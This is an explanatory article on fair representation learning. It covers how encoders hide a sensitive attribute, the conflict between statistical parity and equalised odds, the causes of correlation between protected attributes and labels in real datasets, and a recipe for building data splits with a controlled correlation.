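# Correlated sensitive and target attributes as a test of fair representation learning

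## What is fair representation learning, and what does it promise?

Fair representation learning is a group of machine-learning techniques that convert records about people into a new numerical form, which should hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, and still be useful for predicting other things. Usually, a data owner encodes every record in a dataset and gives only the encoded records to outside users, who each train a predictor for a purpose the owner may never learn. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) gives the example of digital footprint data sold on a marketplace. Buyers can use the data to predict loan default, but also sexual orientation or political ideology. The seller does not know which they will choose and does not trust them to treat groups fairly.

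The same arrangement can exist inside one company. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a leadership that sets the fairness rule, one team that encodes the customer data, and engineering, sales and marketing teams that build models on the result. The trusted team that encodes the data does the work of ensuring fairness. Otherwise, each team would have to build its own fair model from raw data, and the leadership would have to audit all of them. The promise is that any predictor built on the encoded data will be fair, even if the person building it takes no interest in fairness. This kind of reuse is now routine, as developers typically train a large model once and then adapt its internal representations to many tasks (*FairNVT*, 2026).

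Deleting the sensitive column from the dataset does not achieve this, because other columns carry the same information. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, cites the link between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. A model that never sees ethnicity can still infer it from the ZIP code.

### Encoder, probe and balanced accuracy

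Let X be a raw record, S the sensitive attribute and Y the target attribute, or label, that a user wants to predict. S and Y are each 0 or 1. The owner trains an encoder, a function f that turns X into a vector Z = f(X), the representation. A user then trains a predictor that takes Z and outputs a guess Ŷ. The owner may use S to train the encoder, but the finished encoder does not take S as an input, so the owner can encode new people without asking for their group.

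Researchers test whether Z conceals S by freezing the encoder and training a fresh classifier, called a probe, to predict S from Z. They can score the probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. For example, if 72.5% of the borrowers in a dataset default, a classifier that always predicts default has 72.5% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

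Shen and colleagues connect the probe's score to the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all values of Z. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. If the distance is α, the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 1/2 + α/2. A real probe may score lower, so a failed probe is evidence, but not proof, that Z conceals S. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that a user with a more powerful model than the owner's may recover the sensitive attribute.

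### Two measures of fairness

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

Equalised odds requires equal rates among people who share the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 this is the true-positive rate, and for y = 0 it is the false-positive rate.

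*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates both measures with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants for a full review. Of 8,000 applicants, 6,000 have long work experience and 2,000 are young. A third of the experienced group (2,000 people) repays on time, compared with a tenth of the young group (200 people). These shares are the groups' base rates, and the absolute difference between them, here 0.23, is the base-rate gap δ. The table gives the counts for two classifiers the bank might use.

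| | Classifier 1, experienced | Classifier 1, young | Classifier 2, experienced | Classifier 2, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Repay on time | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Repay and preselected | 1,400 | 140 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Default and preselected | 1,200 | 540 | 400 | 460 |
| Share preselected | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True-positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
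| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Classifier 1 satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same for young and experienced applicants, but it preselects 43% of the experienced group and 34% of the young group. Classifier 2 satisfies statistical parity because it preselects 30% of each group. It does this by preselecting 26% of the young applicants who will default, compared with 10% of the experienced applicants who will.

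The choice of fairness measure depends partly on what can be observed. Statistical parity doesn't require true labels, and Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent test when an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation. Equalised odds requires reliable labels. Loan repayment is fairly objective, but labels for who "should have been hired" usually come from past decisions that may have been biased.

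### What independence guarantees

Suppose the encoder succeeds completely, so that Z has the same distribution in both groups. In symbols, Z ⊥ S: Z is statistically independent of S. Let h(z) be the probability that a user's predictor answers "yes" on seeing the representation z. The rate of positive predictions in group s is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = Σ h(z) · P(Z = z | S = s), summed over all z.

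The term h(z) does not depend on the group because z is the predictor's only input, and P(Z = z | S = s) does not depend on the group because Z is independent of S. The two groups therefore have the same rate of positive predictions for any h, so even a user who wanted to discriminate could not break statistical parity. If the two groups' distributions of Z are instead a distance α apart, the parity gap of any predictor is at most α.

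The guarantee applies only if the predictor receives nothing but Z, so it does not cover a user who joins the encoded records to other information about the same people. This could realistically happen, since Shen and colleagues expect users to obtain their labels by linking records through names, email addresses or social security numbers.

Equalised odds does not follow from independence. The share of positive predictions in a group is a weighted average of its true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR), with the base rate as the weight. Write q for the share of positive predictions and p for the base rate. Then in each group

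q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR.

If equalised odds holds, both groups share one TPR and one FPR, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) · (TPR − FPR).

For Classifier 1 the right-hand side is 0.233 × 0.4, or about 0.093, which is the difference between its two preselection rates. If statistical parity also holds, the left-hand side is zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR preselects defaulters at the same rate as people who repay. Bargh and colleagues prove the result in this form. When base rates differ, an informative predictor built on a perfectly independent Z must therefore violate equalised odds and make errors in at least one group.

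Equal base rates remove this conflict but do not guarantee equalised odds. Let Z be a fair coin flip, independent of S, and let the label Y equal Z in group 0 and the opposite of Z in group 1. Both base rates are 50%. The predictor Ŷ = Z is always right in group 0 and always wrong in group 1, which is the largest possible violation of equalised odds. Shen and colleagues make the general point that a representation can hide S across the whole population but still leave it exploitable among people who share a label.

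Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the conflict on real data. In one benchmark, a Dutch tabular dataset, they widened the gap in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. Training without a fairness constraint gave a parity gap of 0.30 and an odds gap of 0.05. Pushing Z towards independence from S reduced the parity gap to 0.01 but raised the odds gap to 0.31. They also tested a different condition, that Z be independent of S among people with the same label (Z ⊥ S | Y). This condition implies equalised odds, and it reduced the odds gap to 0.03 but left the parity gap at 0.27. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer full independence over it. But an encoder can enforce it only if the owner knows Y during training, and an owner who does not know the users' tasks does not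 have Y. Such an owner can use independence to guarantee statistical parity, but not equalised odds.

### How the main methods hide S

The idea of an impartial party who encodes people before vendors classify them goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2012 paper by Dwork, Hardt and others. Their scheme required a ready-made measure of how similar any two people are, and it offered no procedure for encoding people outside the original dataset. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, turned the idea into a learning problem, and the field dates from that paper. Their encoder assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a small set of prototypes, which are learned points in the space of the raw data. The closer a prototype lies to the person, the higher its probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

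L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y.

L_z sums, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment. L_x is the error in reconstructing X from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting Y. The paper received a Test of Time award ten years later. In the accompanying talk, *Learning Fair Representations* (2023), Zemel, Wu and colleagues recalled that they had first tried to train the encoder against a second function that predicted S, but the training was unstable, so they used prototypes as a tractable substitute. The 2013 method is still used as a baseline, for example in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

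According to Cerrato and colleagues, most later methods minimise a weighted sum of only two losses, one for predicting Y and one for fairness, and differ in how they compute the fairness loss. Pouget and colleagues note that many prominent methods drop the reconstruction term, so training does not reward the encoder for preserving anything beyond the one label it trains on.

Adversarial methods return to the idea that Zemel and colleagues had set aside. One neural network, the encoder, produces Z, and another, the adversary, learns to predict S from it. The encoder's loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse and when a third network predicts Y well. The networks train together until, ideally, the adversary does no better than chance. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, showed that the adversary's objective determines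 which kind of fairness results. Statistical parity and equalised odds need different objectives, and the one for equalised odds requires the label Y.

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder outputs a probability distribution for each record X instead of a single vector. The system draws Z at random from that distribution, and the decoder is trained to rebuild X from Z. A standard term in the loss keeps the distributions close to a simple reference distribution, which limits how much information Z can carry. To hide S, Louizos and colleagues add a penalty on differences between the two groups' distributions of Z, while Moyer and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. Some versions also disentangle the representation, confining information about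 S to a separate part of Z that the owner can drop.

Distribution matching directly minimises a chosen distance between the groups' distributions of Z, without an adversary or a random draw. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, favour integral probability metrics, which include the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy. Such a metric is the largest difference in average value between the groups, taken over a set of test functions. If the set includes the user's predictor, that predictor's parity gap (in average score) cannot exceed the metric, so the owner can bound the gap for predictors that nobody has built yet. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach, concept erasure, which estimates the directions in feature space along which the groups differ and removes them from the representation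 by projection.

### Where the field stands

These methods probably don't hide S as well as their designers intended. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight of them on six datasets, which took about 225,000 model fits. They used AutoML, software that searches automatically for the best classifier and settings, to probe for S, which took another 110,000 fits. At strong fairness settings, the probes predicted S at close to chance for methods that add randomness or round Z to a few values. For deterministic methods, including an adversarial one and the 2013 prototypes, the probes often predicted S well above chance. A theoretical reason is that if every layer of a network maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs, Z holds exactly as much information about S as X did, and training can only make that information harder to extract.

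The adversarial method's decisions on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, looked fair, but the probes could still predict S from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest the decisions looked fair because a classifier that predicts Y poorly will also treat the groups more equally when S and Y are correlated. A small parity gap is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has hidden S.

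The correlation also limits what an ideal encoder could do. If Z preserved the bank's repayment label perfectly, anyone could guess "experienced" for those who repay and "young" for those who default, and predict age group with a balanced accuracy of 1/2 + δ/2, or about 62%. Z would reveal S through Y alone. In *CAD-VAE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues call strict independence often unrealistic when the target and the sensitive attribute are naturally correlated. Owners who insist on independence, or come as close to it as their method allows, have to give up some of the information Z carries about Y.

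## Why do real datasets tie protected attributes to task labels?

A gap in base rates like the invented bank's can have several causes, and a remedy that suits one can do harm when the cause is different. In *No Fair Lunch* (2023), Jones, Castro and colleagues sort the causes for medical imaging into three families. They first distinguish the label Y from D, the condition Y is supposed to record, which is not in the dataset. For a hospital patient, D is the disease and Y is the diagnosis on file.

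A scan X contains features that the disease causes, X_D, and features that come with the patient's group, X_S. In a photograph of a skin lesion, with race as the sensitive attribute, X_D is the lesion and X_S is the pigmentation of the skin around it. The dataset is unbiased, in this statistical sense, if X_S tells you nothing more about Y once you know X_D:

P(Y | X_D, X_S) = P(Y | X_D).

This condition can fail if the groups differ in how often they have the disease, how the disease looks, or how annotators label it.

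### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

In a prevalence disparity, the probability of disease, P(D | S), depends on the sensitive attribute S. For example, older people develop Alzheimer's disease more often than younger people. A model trained to predict outcomes from brain scans will therefore also learn to infer age, because age helps the prediction.

In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in the two groups, so P(X_D | D, S) depends on S. For example, if hospitals in one region refer patients for ultrasound early and hospitals in another refer them late, scans from the second region will show more advanced disease. A model can detect the region from traces that the local scanners leave in the image and adjust its predictions to match, which will cause errors once the referral policies are the same.

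In an annotation disparity, P(Y | D, S) depends on S. Suppose that a hospital network extracts chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports using a language model trained on far more English than Spanish. The model will mislabel a larger share of patients whose reports are in Spanish. Like the ultrasound case, this is an illustration by Jones and colleagues, not a measured case.

Only two of these mechanisms can change the base rates. The recorded base rate in group s is

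For a binary variable D, the rate of positive labels in group s is P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(Y = 1 | D = d, S = s) · P(D = d | S = s), summed over d = 0 and d = 1. This rate can differ between groups because D is distributed differently in each group, because the rate of positive labels at a given value of D differs, or both.

Prevalence affects the second factor and annotation affects the first. If 40% of each group is ill but annotators miss a quarter of the cases in one group, the recorded base rates are 40% and 30%, so δ is 0.10 even though the true rates are equal. Presentation affects neither factor, so it can make the sensitive attribute S useful for predicting Y even when the base rates are equal. The base-rate gap is therefore an incomplete measure of how entangled S and Y are in a dataset.

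### Selection

The way people enter a dataset can also create a correlation that does not exist in the population. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 cases of skin cancer. A clinic sees everyone with cancer. It also sees half of the 900 healthy people in group A, who come for check-ups, but only a tenth of those in group B, who have trouble getting an appointment. The clinic's records then contain 550 people from group A, of whom 18% have cancer, and 190 people from group B, of whom 53% do. The base-rate gap in the records is 0.34, although the population has none.

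This requires selection to depend on both attributes. If the clinic had seen proportionally fewer sick and healthy people from group B, that group's base rate would have stayed at 10%. Jones and colleagues give a similar example, in which unequal access to dermatology clinics skews the disease rates for different racial groups in a model's data. They add that selection can also produce presentation and annotation disparities.

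Selection probably affects photographs too. CelebA, a standard collection of 202,599 celebrity images, contains only people the media chose to photograph. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, cite research on films in which leading female characters are mostly in their 20s and 30s, and leading male characters in their 30s and 40s. Casting could therefore explain part of any link between gender and looking young in CelebA.

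### How large are the gaps?

Adult is a table of US census records, and its usual label is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In the version that Shen and colleagues processed, 31.6% of men and 12.1% of women earn that much, so δ is about 0.20.

CelebA has 40 yes/no attributes per image. One of them, "Male", records how the person looked to the labeler, not how the person identifies. The table below gives the base-rate gaps between men and women that follow from Shen and colleagues' results. It also gives the share of women among the images that have each attribute, taken from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019).

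| CelebA attribute | Base-rate gap between men and women | Share of women among images with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.80 | 99% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.27 | 0% |
| Blond hair | 0.22 | 94% |
| Goatee | 0.15 | 0% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.10 | 21% |
| Grey hair | 0.07 | 15% |
| Wearing hat | 0.06 | 30% |
| Bald | 0.05 | 0% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. Nearly everyone with the "bald" label is a man, yet the gap between men and women is only 0.05 because few men are bald. The label almost determines a person's gender when it is present, but it rarely is. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that 29,983 images, or 14.8%, have the blond label. Combined with the gap of 0.22 and the 94% share of women among blond people, this implies that about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond.

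CelebA also provides something close to a measurement of annotation disparity, because its "Attractive" label reflects the annotators' opinions. Park and He bundled other attributes that tend to occur together, and estimated how each bundle changes the odds of an "Attractive" label for women and for men. Women received the label more often overall, but a bundle of ageing and masculine traits, compared with a youthful and feminine one, lowered the odds much more for women than for men. This fits a double standard among the annotators, although the attributes capture only part of what they saw in each photograph.

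### Web-scale images and text

Developers now train many models on web data that has no gender labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, added such labels to a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They ran a person detector over the images and then a classifier for perceived gender, which matched the consensus of three other models on 97.2% of test cases. They detected about 200 million people, of whom the classifier labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men appeared with crime-related caption words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and people the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with such words about three times as often.

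They then asked how much of the bias in trained models follows from these co-occurrences. For each of more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images captioned with the word that showed only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They also measured whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit from the data to the model had an R², the proportion of variance explained, of between 0.57 and 0.71, with the highest value when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which trained on a larger collection from the same family, R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

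Girrbach and colleagues report that direct co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how well the differences between words in the data match the differences between words in the model. It therefore doesn't capture any extra lean towards men that is the same for every word. The study is correlational, as nobody retrained CLIP on altered data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with non-white people.

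Audits of text find similar imbalances, but these are less closely tied to the finished model's behaviour. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the open dataset used to train the language model OLMo, for sentences that mention both an occupation and a gendered word. Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were rarer in the text than in US labour statistics. OLMo's output reproduced the imbalance and slightly amplified it. Further training on instructions reduced it, but stereotypes about particular jobs persisted.

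Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a case in which a model's gender associations differed from those in its training data. They asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. The odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first round of fine-tuning and 3.1 times after the last. But the text for the first round contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and it linked most of the occupations with men. Part of the initial increase may come from the prompts, which were worded differently for the base model. The later increase can't, since the fine-tuned versions all received the same instructions.

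A stronger test is to change the data and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint on the edited text. They conclude that current methods for finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. Co-occurrence in the training data explains much of the bias for images, but we cannot infer a model's bias from its dataset.

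### Why deleting the column does not help

An owner might hope to break the tie by deleting S from the data. The earlier example of ZIP codes and ethnicity showed why this fails in principle, and a short formula shows how badly. Without the S column, the best possible prediction of Y from X is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, S = s) · P(S = s | X), summed over the groups.

Without a column for the protected attribute, the prediction is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the probability, given X, that the person belongs to that group. Suppose that a faint shadow on a chest X-ray means disease in 30% of men and 10% of women. If the rest of the scan shows with 98% probability that the patient is a man, the prediction is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 10% = 29.6%, almost the same as with the column. If the scan contains no information about sex, and half the patients are men, the prediction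 is 20% for everyone with the shadow.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) defines subgroup separability as how easily the group can be predicted from the input, and measures it on medical images. Classifiers trained to predict the group were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing). On two chest X-ray datasets, the AUC was 0.98 and 0.99 for sex, 0.94 and 0.95 for race, and 0.92 and 0.93 for age. For sex, it was much lower in photographs of skin lesions (0.72) and of the retina (0.64). Deleting the column that records the group therefore removes almost no information about the group from the chest X-ray datasets, but may remove a good deal from the retinal photographs.

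Tabular data can also reveal a protected attribute after its column is removed. Shen and colleagues left gender out of Adult's features and trained an encoder only to reconstruct the remaining ones, yet a probe still predicted gender with 84.6% balanced accuracy. The income label alone would give only about 60%. Most of the information about gender therefore comes from other columns, such as occupation and education, and would remain even if men and women earned the same.

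### Fact or injustice

The disease rate in a dataset can differ between groups for legitimate or unjust reasons. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a doctor who ignored it would make worse predictions. Unequal access to a skin clinic is an injustice, and a model that learns from the resulting data will misjudge patients elsewhere. Jones and colleagues give similar pairs of examples for the other mechanisms. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, while ultrasound scans differ because of referral policy. Doctors who diagnose osteoporosis take age into account for good reason, so patients with similar scans may receive different labels. Labels can also differ without good reason, as when a language model reads Spanish reports badly.

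In each pair, we cannot recover the causal structure from observational data alone. The records of the skin clinic above show cancer in 18% of group A and 53% of group B. I produced these numbers by restricting who gets an appointment, but I could have produced exactly the same ones by making the disease more common in group B or by having annotators overdiagnose it there.

 

The right remedy and fairness measure depend on why the attribute and label are correlated. If age predicts Alzheimer's disease, hiding age from the model discards medical information. If a clinic's admissions created the link between race and skin cancer, it may be appropriate to hide race from the model or resample the data to balance the groups. Jones and colleagues favour measures that take the labels at face value, such as equal true-positive rates, when every cause of the gap between groups is legitimate, and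 statistical parity when some causes are unjust.

Their rule of thumb is to imagine the setting in which people will use the model and ask whether the link between group and label would still exist there. A link that comes from a biological difference would, but one that comes from a past labelling policy might not. The rule is useful, but it makes the decision depend on a judgement about medicine and ethics rather than on the data, and they expect a medical ethicist will often have to make that judgement.

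Outside evidence can narrow the question. A hospital can relabel a sample of scans under one policy, which would expose an annotation disparity. Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with labour statistics and found that it underrepresents women relative to the workforce, so the text distorts the world as well as reflecting it. But workforce figures cannot settle whether the share of women in a job results from free choice or discrimination, and the same uncertainty applies to the income gap in Adult.

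### Why real data alone make a poor test

To measure how a debiasing method copes with correlation, a researcher would ideally raise δ step by step and hold everything else fixed. A real dataset has only one value of δ for each pair of attributes. In CelebA, δ ranges from 0.05 for baldness to 0.80 for lipstick, but these attributes appear in different parts of the picture, and one may be harder to detect than the other. If a method does worse on lipstick, the correlation is only one possible reason.

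In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a chest X-ray dataset may contain more ill men than ill women because of some combination of physiology, demographics and past disparities in healthcare. A proper test of a method that removes unjust correlations needs biased training data and unbiased test data. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a real dataset, and if they had an unbiased one, they could train on it and would not need the method.

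Finally, attributes correlate with one another. Park and He report that in CelebA, lipstick has a correlation of −0.79 with "Male" and 0.80 with heavy makeup. Facial hair, signs of ageing, larger body size and neckties cluster with "Male". By the counts in *Decompose-and-Compose*, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of everyone else. Short hair also seems to be less common among blond people, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so nobody can correct for this correlation.

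Because many attributes in real datasets are correlated with gender, it is hard to find an unrelated one for testing whether a method that hides gender also removes other information. If hiding gender lowers accuracy on wavy hair, the method may have destroyed information it should have kept, or it may have removed a real link between wavy hair and gender. Researchers therefore set the correlation themselves by generating images, resampling photographs or, as Jones and colleagues did with medical scans, deliberately corrupting one group's records. They accept that these artificial biases are unlikely to be as complex as real ones.

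## How do you build a data split with a chosen correlation?

A controlled-correlation split is a training or test set in which the researcher chooses the correlation between two attributes. To build one, the researcher decides how many examples of each combination of the two attributes to include, then draws that many at random from a larger pool. Several splits that differ only in the strength of the correlation let the researcher test how a method responds to it, which isn't possible with a single real dataset because it has only one correlation.

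*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) explains why the correlation matters. If the label is independent of the sensitive attribute, an accurate classifier will have a small parity gap anyway, so a small gap is not evidence that a fairness method works.

### The recipe

1. Choose two yes/no attributes, one as the sensitive attribute S and the other as the label Y. If an attribute has more than two values, keep two of them or cut its range in the middle.
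2. Fix the group sizes and the label's overall rate. The simplest choice is half and half for both, so P(S = 1) = 1/2 and P(Y = 1) = 1/2.
3. Choose the base-rate gap δ, from 0 to 1, and set P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = (1 + δ)/2 and P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = (1 − δ)/2. These rates differ by δ and average 1/2, as step 2 requires.
4. Choose the total number of examples, T, and turn the rates into four cell counts. The cells (S = 0, Y = 1) and (S = 1, Y = 0) get T(1 + δ)/4 examples each, and the other two get T(1 − δ)/4 each.
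5. Fill each cell by drawing at random from all the available examples with that combination. Every other attribute should have the same distribution in all four cells.
6. Compute δ, φ and the correlations with the other attributes from the finished split.

For example, a split of 8,000 images with δ = 0.6 has 4,000 images in each group, with base rates of 80% for S = 0 and 20% for S = 1. The S = 0 group therefore has 3,200 images with Y = 1 and 800 with Y = 0, while the S = 1 group has 800 with Y = 1 and 3,200 with Y = 0. The difference in base rates is 3,200/4,000 − 800/4,000 = 0.6, which matches δ.

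The phi coefficient comes from the same four counts. Multiply the two cells in which S and Y agree, subtract the product of the two cells in which they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four margins (the totals for S = 0, S = 1, Y = 0 and Y = 1):

φ = (800 × 800 − 3,200 × 3,200) / √(4,000 × 4,000 × 4,000 × 4,000) = −0.6.

The sign is negative only because the group coded 1 has the lower base rate. Swapping the codes would make it positive.

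δ can also be seen as the share of images in which S fully determines Y, with S and Y independent across the remaining 1 − δ. In the example, δ = 0.6, so 4,800 fully aligned images add 2,400 to each large cell and 3,200 independent images add 800 to every cell, which gives the same counts as before.

### Checking that the rest is independent

Random draws rarely match the pool's proportions exactly. Suppose the pool has an unrelated attribute W, such as object size, that is "large" in half of all images. The share of large objects will typically be 1.8 percentage points away from 50% in a cell of 800 images, and 0.9 points away in a cell of 3,200. Over the full 8,000 images, the φ between W and S will typically be about 0.01 in absolute value. A value of 0.05 would indicate a mistake in the sampling. For an exact match, a researcher can also fix the number of large and small objects in each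 cell.

W should be compared across all four cells, because checking it against S and Y separately can miss a dependence. Suppose W is 1 when S and Y differ and 0 otherwise. In the example, W is then 1 for 80% of each group and 80% of each label class, so it has no correlation with S or with Y, yet W and S together determine Y. Comparing the cells reveals this, because the rate of W = 1 is 100% in the two cells where S and Y differ and 0% in the other two.

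### How large the split can be

Suppose the pool holds N images for every combination of S and Y. The large cells run out first. Each needs T(1 + δ)/4 images, which cannot exceed N, so the largest possible split has

T = 4N/(1 + δ).

The largest possible split has 4N images at δ = 0 and 2N at δ = 1. If a researcher always used the largest split, the training set would shrink as the correlation rose, and a drop in accuracy could come from either the smaller training set or the higher correlation. Fixing the total at 2N avoids this because a split of that size is possible at every δ. The table shows the cell counts for N = 4,000 and T = 8,000.

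| δ | S = 0, Y = 1 | S = 0, Y = 0 | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 1, Y = 0 | Largest possible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 13,333 |
| 0.6 | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 3,800 | 200 | 200 | 3,800 | 8,421 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Reusing images across splits also helps. Going from δ = 0.6 to δ = 0.9 means removing 600 images from each small cell and adding 600 to each large one. If the other 6,800 images stay the same, less of the difference in results comes from random sampling.

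### What happens at δ = 1

At δ = 1 the base rates are 100% and 0%. Group 0 has no negative labels and group 1 has no positive ones, so two cells are empty. Y and S then divide the training images in exactly the same way, so no image shows which of the two a classifier is supposed to learn. A classifier that detects only S makes no errors on Y on these images.

Some methods and measures also stop working at δ = 1. Giving more weight to examples from rare cells is a common remedy for imbalance, but it doesn't help when a cell is empty. Equalised odds compares the groups' true-positive rates, and group 1 has no positives, so its rate is undefined. Shen and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that both base rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. A researcher can still train on a δ = 1 split as an extreme case, but needs a test set with all four cells to see what the model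 has learned. At δ = 0.95, a split of 8,000 images still has 100 in each small cell.

### When φ and δ differ

So far φ and δ have been equal in size because both attributes are split half and half. In general, write r for the share of people in group 1 and p for the overall rate of positive labels. Then

|φ| = δ · √( r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p)) ).

The base-rate gap and φ are equal when r = p or r = 1 − p, and they differ most when one attribute is much rarer than the other. In CelebA, about 42% of the images show men. Blond hair appears in 14.8% of the images and has a base-rate gap of 0.22 but a φ of about 0.31. Baldness appears in about 2% and has a gap of 0.05 but a φ of about 0.17.

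This is because δ measures the link in only one direction, from gender to baldness. In the other direction, the gap between the share of men among bald people and the share of men among everyone else is about 0.59. The size of φ is the geometric mean of the two gaps, the square root of 0.05 × 0.59.

To build a split with uneven margins, replace the rates in step 3 with

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = p + rδ and P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = p − (1 − r)δ.

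These rates still differ by δ and average p, but δ is now limited because neither rate can go below 0 or above 1. If the groups are equal in size and only 10% of people have the label, the largest possible gap is 0.2, when everyone with the label is in group 0. φ is then 1/3. A researcher who reports "the maximum correlation" for a rare label may therefore mean a φ of 0.33, so it is best to give all four cell counts.

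### Images in every combination

The recipe needs a pool with enough examples in all four cells. The easiest source is a dataset with a rendered image or photograph of every combination of a few properties. The best known is dSprites, which contains 64 × 64-pixel images of white shapes on a black background. It has one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 images.

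Suppose S is the shape (square or heart, excluding ellipses) and Y is whether the shape lies in the right-hand 16 columns. Each cell has 6 × 40 × 16 × 32 = 122,880 images, so a split with δ = 0.6 can have up to 307,200 images. Size, orientation and vertical position are unrelated to both attributes by construction. Shen and colleagues sampled their Correlated MPI3D benchmark from a similar collection of pictures of a robot arm holding objects.

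Properties with many values allow a smoother recipe. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, number the values of two properties, c₁ and c₂, and sample each pair with a probability proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² ).

Pairs become rarer the farther they are from the line c₁ = αc₂. The constant α adjusts for the two properties having different numbers of values. A smaller σ keeps pairs closer to the line, which makes the correlation stronger. All other properties stay uniformly distributed. Träuble and colleagues used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as fractions of the properties' range, and an uncorrelated version. If both properties have many values and a researcher splits each one at the middle, the base-rate gaps are roughly 0.62, 0.30 and 0.12, respectively, so the strongest setting is close to the worked example above.

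The printed definition of α is the highest value of c₂ divided by the highest value of c₁. This looks like a misprint, because a line from corner to corner needs the inverse ratio. The two ratios are equal when both properties have the same number of values.

Some researchers correlate more than one pair of attributes. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) has settings for dSprites with one or two correlated pairs, and others in which a single property, such as shape, correlates with every other property. The latter are closer to face data, where gender is linked to many attributes, but they leave no unrelated label for measuring the unintended loss of other information.

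In *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations* (2024), the sensitive attribute is an object's size, and each shape has its own distribution of sizes. Heart sizes follow a power law, square sizes follow its mirror image, and circle sizes follow a normal distribution. This dependence is more varied than the recipe for yes/no attributes allows, and no single number such as δ describes it fully.

### Painting an attribute onto images

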